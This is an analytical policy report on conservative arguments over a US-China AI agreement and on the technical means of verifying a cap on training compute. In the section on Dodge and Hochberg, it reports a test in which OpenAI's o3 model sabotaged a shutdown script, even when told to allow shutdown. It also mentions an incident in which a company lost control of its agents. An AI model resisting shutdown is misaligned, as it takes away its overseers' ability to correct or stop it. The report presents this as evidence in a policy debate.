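Few Republicans in Congress have had to explain in detail why they would accept or refuse an agreement with China on AI. Conservative think tanks, former officials and commentators have made more detailed arguments, which senators could borrow. Supporters don't ask Americans to trust Beijing, because they think verification could take the place of trust. Opponents expect China to cheat, or think the United States would do better to stay ahead without accepting limits.

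### The arguments for an agreement

Cole Salvador, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded in 2021, supports an agreement. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (2026), he praised Trump for discussing guardrails with Xi in Beijing. He argued that new AI models could help terrorists launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that Washington needs China at the table because dangerous development abroad also threatens Americans. He conceded that China has not been a trusted competitor and that "undue burdens" on American companies could threaten innovation. To address these concerns, he proposed technical verification and terms that leave room for innovation, but he did not describe either in detail. The institute published the article under his name, not as a statement of its own policy.

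Salvador hoped the two governments would reach "implementable agreements" on proliferation and acceptable uses of AI by September. The September summit produced only a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. Still, his proposal is easier to defend to Republicans than a cap on training, because it would let American companies keep building more capable models.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In June 2025 he told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was in two races with China. He wanted America to win the first, for commercial and military advantage, by protecting its technology, cutting regulation and getting AI to its armed forces faster. He said the second, the race to superintelligence, could not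 be won, "only survived", because a superintelligent system could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses if it fell into the wrong hands or lacked guardrails.

Beall said that a treaty might be needed, but he did not ask Congress for one right away. He said that Washington should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and that a deal might be possible if both sides could verify it. A China hawk could agree with these positions while voting for every export control.

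The argument depends on whether the country that built superintelligence first could control it. If so, being first would be an enormous advantage, and accepting a limit would mean giving up that advantage. The Hugging Face attack showed that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents, but it did not show whether people could control a far more capable system.

In April 2026 Beall and two other American researchers, who did not represent the US government, traveled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI with Chinese officials, academics and company representatives. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue and that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Republican Senator Steve Daines was due to lead a bipartisan delegation to the same cities at about the same time, but he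 is leaving the Senate in January.

Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, has argued that Republicans should want to negotiate an agreement before Democrats do. In *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy — Fast*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he predicted that a "grand bargain" with China would take either a Democratic or a Republican form. He expected Democrats to negotiate politely and accept caps and surveillance, and Republicans to use trade-war pressure, keep the most powerful models classified and below superintelligence, and protect people's right to run decentralized AI. Dugan would enforce the bargain with the threat of war, which would probably scare off more senators than it attracted.

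In The Western Journal's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit*, Dugan argued instead that China's leaders value order and do not want superintelligence, but fear they need it to compete with the United States. A treaty that removed this fear could suit them. He imagined terms on exports from Taiwan, a joint task force against rogue AI and a safety pledge on AI that improves itself. Xi's calls for human control are consistent with this account of Beijing's motives, but also with a wish to slow the United States down.

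Both commentaries carry a notice that they do not represent the Daily Caller News Foundation's position. They show that conservative outlets will publish the case for a treaty, but they do not show that many of those outlets' readers accept it. The *Washington Examiner* has published both sides. In May, *The US-China AI war heats up* accused Chinese developers of nearly catching up by "highly suspicious means" and called for a response. In September, *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure a strong agreement with Xi.

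### Whether a treaty could count and cap AI

The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that specializes in nuclear strategy, has published the most detailed conservative case against an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues mainly that arms control counts weapons and caps their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. According to a notice on the article, the views are their own.

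The article points out that one model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help with protein design in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and the article claims inspections and caps would not work on any of them. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.

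The objection is strongest against rules on how people use a model. A cap on training compute would avoid much of it by applying to every large training run, whatever its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise covers chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. But a general cap would sacrifice more civilian benefits than most arms control does. Destroying the SS-20 missiles took nothing useful from Soviet industry, whereas a cap on frontier models could hold back medicine and programming along with cyberattacks.

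Dodge and Hochberg's own policy makes it harder to claim that no one can limit the inputs. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power. If governments can track chips well enough to withhold them, they can also count many of them. Counting is still harder, because Washington can deny China chips by watching a small number of suppliers, mostly in friendly countries, but would need information from inside China to count the chips there, including those made domestically.

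The article also acknowledges that some chips evade the existing controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would be a problem for a treaty, but it is already a problem for the alternative the article proposes. The article's argument shows that an AI treaty would be costlier and harder to define than a missile treaty, but not that a cap is impossible.

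Dodge and Hochberg take AI's risks seriously. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script meant to shut it down, and did so in seven of 100 runs even when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of the most advanced systems, yet they want the United States to advance as quickly as possible while denying China the means to follow. That might preserve the American lead, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of its own model. Beall's distinction between the two races is the best reply to them.

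### Sovereignty and the Constitution

The sovereignty objection to AI rules is partly about who would write them. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing would set the rules in such a body, and they call multilateral frameworks for AI a diversion at best and in reality "an attack vector". Trump objected more broadly in Shenzhen, rejecting global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

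An agreement between only the United States and China would answer most of the objections about sovereignty. The INF Treaty had no international agency, and Soviet inspectors could not tell an American company what to make. A Republican sponsor could adopt the same design, but would find it much harder to defend the international body proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

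A bilateral treaty could still give China some power over American companies. Training methods change quickly, so a cap agreed in 2027 might need revision a year later. If both governments had to approve every change, China could veto a higher limit. The treaty could expire after a few years or permit withdrawal at short notice, which would reduce the loss of American sovereignty but also make it easier for China to leave.

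Some conservatives also worry about how an agreement would affect rights at home. Dugan argued that the First and Second Amendments protect decentralized AI. He also reported that Dean Ball, a co-author of the White House's AI Action Plan, had questioned how authoritarian the world would have to be under a treaty to pause AI. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court said that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's restraints. A ban on publishing model weights would therefore face the same First Amendment challenge under a treaty as under an ordinary law.

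The Senate has already guarded against unwanted searches by requiring warrants for some inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Similar conditions on an AI treaty would protect American companies, though if an American judge refused a warrant, Beijing could cite that to refuse inspections too. The sovereignty objection is therefore much stronger against a new global authority than against a bilateral agreement to which the Senate could attach conditions.

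### The burden on American companies

David Sacks, the most prominent opponent of new AI rules among Trump's advisers, argues that regulation could cause America to lose its lead over China. In June 2026 he put that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks left his post as the president's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in May 2026 but still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He is also a venture capitalist with technology investments.

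Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that the industry should pace its progress, he told them to do it themselves. In a post reported in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that the companies already had good business reasons to trade some power for reliability, since they could face huge liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He suspected that they were requesting regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

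Yet in an interview that month he said that if "we just pause all development, they [the Chinese] will race ahead" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The two statements are consistent only if he expects a voluntary slowdown to be much smaller than a pause, because a large one would carry the same risk that he sees in a government pause. A company that slowed down alone would also lose customers to American as well as Chinese competitors.

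The best argument supporters of an agreement can offer a senator worried about American business is that a reciprocal rule would also restrain Chinese companies, unlike a voluntary American promise. This argument is convincing only if the burdens are equal. American companies spend far more on AI computing, so an equal cap on the largest training runs would stop more of their projects, at least at first. Requirements to report incidents and to test whether models can help people make biological weapons would burden them much less.

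### Whether the country in the lead should accept limits

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. They assume that China would not comply. If both countries obeyed a limit, its effect on the American lead would depend on what the limit was.

To see how caps and pauses differ, consider an invented case in which the largest American training run so far used 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese run used 40.

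| Limit on new training runs | If both countries comply | If only the United States complies |
|---|---|---|
| Both capped at 40 units | The United States keeps its existing models, and China cannot match them by using more compute | China catches up and can overtake |
| Both capped at 100 units | China can reach the American level of compute but not exceed it | China catches up and can overtake |
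| Both stop all frontier training | The gap in existing models remains, unless China narrows it by other means | China catches up and can overtake |

A cap can preserve an American lead only if it is set close to China's current level. Beijing would have little reason to accept such a cap without something in return, such as access to chips. Beijing would more readily accept a cap at the American level, but that would let China catch up even if both countries complied.

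Even the 40-unit cap would not preserve the lead for long, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese company could match the 100-unit American model with a 40-unit run after about 11 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development would therefore restrict certain research as well as the scale of training, though inspectors would find research much harder to check than computers.

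A pause has a similar weakness. While both countries obeyed it, Chinese companies could copy existing American models through distillation and China could build more chip factories, which could leave it in a stronger position when the pause ended. In his warning, Sacks assumes that only the United States would stop. He may be right about a unilateral pause, but supporters of a verified treaty are not proposing one. He also considers China "very unlikely to join a global agreement", but that prediction is not a reason to reject terms China had accepted and was keeping.

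The size of the American lead in AI affects how quickly the United States would need to catch a violation. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian arms control at the State Department in Trump's first term and led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, puts the lead at eight months. If China secretly broke a cap, Washington would have about that long to detect the violation, decide that the evidence was good enough and resume its own training. It might have somewhat longer before China moved clearly ahead, because surpassing the best American models would take more chips and more original research than copying them. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms will have.

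McGuire concludes that Washington should first widen its lead. He thinks much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing might then accept limits in return for even modest constraints on the United States. A longer lead would also give inspectors more time. But a country that feels safely ahead has less reason to limit itself. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, argues nearly the opposite of McGuire, that limits are most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. McGuire's strategy could therefore make China more willing to sign an agreement but Republican senators less willing to support it.

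The free-market R Street Institute wants Washington to talk to Beijing without accepting any binding limit. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties as warnings. The major naval powers agreed to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the others were left with navies planned around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built a huge biological weapons program.

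Neither case supports the institute's conclusion as well as it first seems. The naval treaty allowed Japan only 60 percent of the American battleship tonnage, so it held back the weaker industrial power for over a decade. In 1934 the American navy was still smaller than the treaties permitted, because Congress had not paid for all the ships. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The convention's history is a good argument against an unverified treaty, but a verified one would have to be judged separately.

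R Street has a stronger point about what inspectors would measure. A battleship can be measured by its tonnage, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. A compute cap avoids counting parameters, but compute is also only a rough measure of capability. The case for the leading country to accept limits therefore depends on whether it can catch violations early and resume training quickly. If it can't do both, the opponents are right that the form of the limit hardly matters.

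### China's record with past agreements

Dodge, Hochberg and McGuire all say China has a poor record of keeping agreements. But China has made very different kinds of promises, and some were much easier to check than others.

| China's promise | Could the United States check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies (2015) | Partly | Intrusions fell, but American officials later accused China of violating it |
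| To buy set amounts of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021 | Yes, from trade data | About 58 percent of the target |
| To keep nuclear decisions under human control (2024) | No | Unknown |
| To buy American soybeans (2025) | Yes, from trade data | Apparently on track by May 2026 |
| To halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl (2025) | Partly | New controls and some arrests, but uneven enforcement |

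In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. To prove a violation, investigators had to show who was behind an intrusion and what they meant to do with the stolen material. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers linked to China's intelligence service and accused Beijing of breaking its promise. The agreement may have discouraged some theft for a time, but it included no inspections or penalties.

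The purchase targets were far easier to check. In the trade deal signed in January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought about 58 percent of the promised total, and none of the extra $200 billion. It reached 83 percent of its target for farm products but only 37 percent for energy. The pandemic disrupted trade, and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX reduced aircraft sales, but neither fully explains the shortfall.

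China did better with some of its promises from Trump and Xi's October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea. *The Trump–Xi Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Andrew Harding and Jeff Smith (2026), found that China had generally kept some easily verified ones, including soybean purchases. China lagged on other commitments. On fentanyl, it announced arrests and closed more than 200 websites, and its police gave the FBI intelligence for an American case. But Harding and Smith believe that Beijing tightens and loosens enforcement to gain leverage in negotiations.

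Verification alone did not make China keep its word, since its purchases could also be verified when it missed the 2020 targets. China now risks losing tariff relief if it stops buying soybeans, because both sides can reverse what they conceded at Busan, whereas neither Trump nor Biden penalized it for the earlier shortfall. Dodge and Hochberg make a related point about the Treaty of Versailles, whose members knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to respond. An AI agreement would therefore need a penalty that Washington was prepared to use, such as restoring chip controls it had relaxed. China's purchases are too different from limits on AI to show that such a penalty would work.

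Nuclear talks raise a separate problem, because China has mostly refused to make promises at all. In 2020 it declined Trump's invitation to join talks with Russia, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It held consultations with Biden's officials in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. By then the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile.

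Refusing to negotiate is different from cheating, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that China wants arms control because it plans to cheat. A government that expected to break treaties without being caught would have little to lose by signing them, yet McGuire describes Beijing as extremely skeptical of arms control. Both accounts could still be right if China likes loose frameworks that it helps to write but avoids agreements that would open its facilities to inspection. Offering strict, reciprocal inspections would test this. If Beijing refused, Republicans would have better grounds for opposing an agreement than they have now.

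Harding and Smith accept limited cooperation that serves American interests, but want to keep the chip controls. They warn of an "engagement trap", in which Washington avoids tough measures so as not to spoil the next summit. They do not discuss an AI agreement, but the warning applies to any AI dialogue with regular meetings. The administration has not always fallen into that trap, since it tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit.

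### Beijing's position and its distrust of Washington

China says it wants international cooperation on AI, including on keeping it under human control. It raised the subject with Trump in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). China's account of the Shenzhen summit included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

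Beijing's behavior in earlier talks gives Republicans some reason for doubt. McGuire writes that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the talks who make a stronger claim, that the Chinese delegates refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted the controls. American diplomats also recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

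The Chinese have their own reasons for suspicion. *MAD problem* reports that some in China believe American companies use safety to control how AI develops, and that some fear requests for safety data are a way to take Chinese secrets. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. According to McGuire, leading military strategists in China see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Beijing could therefore be put off by Reagan's success with the INF Treaty, which is what makes the treaty an attractive precedent for Republicans.

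Washington's own conduct, including Trump's withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty, adds to the distrust. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in the same interview in which he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new measures.

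McGuire would keep chip controls out of the safety talks but tighten them, because he thinks China will not accept real limits while it expects to catch up. Tighter controls would confirm the suspicion that Washington wants to hold China back, and Beijing could respond by refusing talks or restricting the minerals American companies need. China threatened countermeasures after the November rule on remote access, yet Xi still met Trump and agreed to more cooperation on AI. That cooperation required very little of Beijing, however, because it included no limits or inspections.

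## The technical evidence on whether China's compliance could be checked

American officials could already check some Chinese promises on AI, but not a promise to cap the training of frontier models. Satellites can find the largest data centers, and inspectors with access could count the chips inside. No one has yet shown that inspectors could tell what those chips were computing if a government was trying to deceive them. Researchers at Oxford and at RAND, an American research organization, think serious work on the technology could make this possible.

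### What a verifier would need to see

An incident channel needs almost no verification because it doesn't restrict what either country can do. Each government would see whether the other answered, and could compare the other's reports with what it knew from other sources. The United States could not be sure of hearing about every incident, since an accident inside a Chinese laboratory might never be reported, but it would be no worse off than it is without a channel.

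*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could verifiably share knowledge about AI risks today if the sender accepted some risk of misuse. But it rates a joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Some measures to keep dangerous models from terrorists would be easy to check. If both countries banned publishing the weights of any model that failed an agreed test, a violation would usually be public. American experts could download the model and run the test themselves, though they might struggle to prove who released it if the developer stayed anonymous.

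It would be harder to check whether a Chinese company protected its weights from theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. It also warns that testing public products would miss models a government used in secret.

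A rule that people must make major military decisions would be nearly impossible to check. A verifier would need to inspect the other side's command systems and weapons software, and a later update could remove the human approval step. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of work. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, proposed an official dialogue on military AI. The two governments could use such talks to define human control, but the talks would not show whether either military practiced it.

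A training limit is easier to check than a military rule because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The verifier has to find the chips and then determine what they are being used for.

### The limits in the Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what this would involve. The draft, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, potentially for decades. It measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

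| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips outside a monitored site | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Owner must move them to a declared site |

The ban on new models is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because no one can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that the four with a numerical limit on training set it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

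### Finding and counting the chips

Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared data centers. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so owners could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

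Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Outside China this looks feasible because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

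At each data center, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, review the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering, as Wasil and colleagues describe in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Inspectors could also monitor what enters and leaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate joint monitoring of data center entrances as highly feasible within two years and think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both countries could monitor them. American inspectors did similar work outside the Votkinsk missile plant, although a chip is far easier to carry out unnoticed than a missile.

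### Checking what the chips compute

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). A data center's operator would have to declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors would need a way to check this. They could repeat a sample of the declared work on trusted computers and compare the results. They could also check whether the center's data traffic and power use matched the declaration. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables could allow a data center to serve customers while making large training runs impractical.

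Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Three use people or intelligence agencies, and three use technology in or around the chips. The table also covers satellites and entrance monitoring, and shows how far each method has developed.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centers | In use |
| Entrance monitoring and cameras | Chips entering or leaving | Equipment exists, but both sides would need access |
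| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Other national intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | In use, but hard for outsiders to confirm |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Pilot projects |
| Power sensors and repeated computations | Work the operator did not declare | Research and pilot projects |
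| Security features inside chips | Which programs the chips ran | Some exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |

The technical methods for checking compliance are still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that existing rules based on training compute had no independent technical way to confirm the figures companies report. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tested whether the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip could help verify its declared work. The data included training hidden within a declared customer service. The test is useful, but a large data center contains many thousands of chips and mixes many kinds of work.

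Engineers have begun to build larger systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that records network traffic and repeats computations on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These optimistic accounts come from companies developing the technology, so independent results from the government-funded team would be better evidence.

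Under the Scher draft, operators would have to switch off chips if inspectors could not tell whether the chips were doing prohibited work. Inspectors can confirm that a data center is shut down far more easily than they can tell permitted computing from prohibited computing. A complete halt at declared sites would therefore be easier to verify today than a cap that let the sites keep serving customers, but it would cost both countries much more.

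### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Register checks cannot find a data center that a government leaves off the register. To find such sites, the Scher draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. It would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but the programs' effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A Chinese engineer would also have to believe that their family could get out of the country.

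As written, the rules for challenge inspections have a serious weakness, because they would let China veto an inspection on its own territory. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but every inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A Republican senator who wanted strict verification could reasonably demand a similar rule.

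### How long a hidden cluster would need

The amount of training a group of chips can do depends on four numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies multiply them to report each customer's computing to the Commerce Department twice a year:

Total operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of activity × number of chips

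An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 H100s would perform about 6.4×10^15 operations a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the Scher draft requires approval, and about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume a faster 8-bit format and 50 percent utilization. On either estimate, the owner of a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could train a modest model without approval, but training a prohibited one would take too long to be practical.

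A larger secret cluster would be much more dangerous. The next table applies the slower assumed speed, 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, to the lowest and highest bans in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed.

| Secret cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
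| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100s if no one is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centers quickly become much harder to detect. A country could therefore break a 10^24 limit within a month at a site that satellites might well miss. To break a 10^27 limit within a year, it would need nearly 80,000 chips, which would be difficult to conceal.

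The looser limit is thus easier to verify but permits much more powerful models. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, so the methods also suit larger limits. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about 4×10^24 operations, four times the maximum in the Scher draft.

The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain. It rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked to conceal them.

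### Smuggled, hidden and scattered chips

Any secret cluster would need chips that inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

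Even a small error in the count of China's chips would matter under a strict limit. If China hid 1 percent of those 1.12 million chips, and each was as fast as an H100, they could perform more than 10^24 operations in less than three days. Smuggled chips would add to the number.

A government could also spread the work over many small clusters, though this is less efficient with current methods. To prevent it, the Scher draft would limit the connections between unmonitored chips and ban research into training across scattered sites. Harack and colleagues assumed such training would become practical with little loss of efficiency, so they wanted verification to cover small data centers too. They still thought governments could verify compliance with data center rules within a few years, but only with a major effort to build and install the equipment.

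If inspectors could track every new chip, the threat from hidden chips would shrink as those chips wore out or became obsolete, though better training methods would tend to increase it.

### Why a fixed limit wears away

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, while other estimates put the factor at six or more. A limit fixed at 10^24 operations would therefore allow more capable models every year, and smaller clusters would become dangerous.

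| Years after the limit takes effect | What 10^24 operations would be worth in today's terms | Cluster as useful as 16 H100s are today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×10^24 to 6×10^24 | 3 to 5 chips |
| 2 | 9×10^24 to 3.6×10^25 | 2 chips or fewer |
| 3 | 2.7×10^25 to 2.2×10^26 | Less than 1 chip |

At the slower rate, a company could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year, or after about seven months at the faster rate. If methods improved threefold a year, the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could also wait two years, then train in about 200 days a model that would take five years to train with today's methods.

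Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed about sevenfold.

The Scher draft would let its director-general lower the training limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A permanent change would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and a government that had secretly found a way to train models with less compute would have reason to veto it.

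The other remedy is to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. Inspectors could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But a small team with ordinary computers could work on a new method and leave little for inspectors to find, so the research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

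### Chinese inspectors in American data centers

Reciprocity would give China the same access to American companies. Under the Scher draft, inspectors from both countries would be on site wherever a company trained a model with more than 10^22 operations, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission for the training. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American training run that used only a hundredth of the prohibited amount of computing.

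The company would also have to show its training code and data to the agreement's technical staff under supervision. Inspectors could not take away files or storage devices, but they could remember an important training method. The technical body would share what it learned with both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI.

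Inspectors could also steal a model in a way they could not steal an SS-20 missile, because anyone who copied the model's weights would have the finished product. Equipment that records the traffic between chips might help a spy copy the weights unless both sides could examine the equipment and control where its data went. American companies also have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so equal rules would expose more American facilities to inspection.

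The proposed remedies would let inspectors test an operator's claims without seeing its secrets. The operator could give them a digital fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors could later choose a sample of the work, have a secure computer repeat it and learn only whether the result matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring both countries to trust the same processor. The record would provide evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would need other tools to decide whether the work was legal.

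Harack and colleagues propose repeating the computations in a data center that both countries have inspected and trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, describes the ideal as proof of compliance that keeps both sides' most important secrets secure. No such center exists yet, and its location would be contentious. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it insisted that no sample taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory. A similar condition for AI would keep American code in the United States, but China would then have to trust a data center there.

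Military and intelligence data centers would be especially difficult to check. The Scher draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That would protect American secrets, but China could claim the same treatment for the sites that American inspectors most want to see.

### How the task compares with counting missiles

Missiles have no civilian use, which makes them easier to verify than AI chips. Once inspectors had watched the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20 missile, they did not need to monitor its use. AI chips remain in use after inspectors count them, and their owners can change what the chips are doing in minutes. An essay in Lawfare that builds on the Oxford report places AI toward the difficult end of the range of things governments might try to verify.

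A violation of an AI agreement could also become serious much faster than a violation of a missile treaty, leaving less time to respond. A secret missile adds only one missile to an arsenal, but the owner of a secretly trained model could copy it onto thousands of chips.

Chips have some features that help inspectors. They need power and cooling, become obsolete within a few years and come from a small number of factories. To keep a large secret cluster up to date, a country would have to keep acquiring new chips.

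Inspectors would not need to find every chip. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal of confirming that undeclared sites do not hold many advanced chips. The Senate accepted a similar standard when it approved the INF Treaty despite the possibility of hidden missiles. But "not many" can mean tens of thousands of chips under a 10^27 limit and only a few hundred under the Scher draft.

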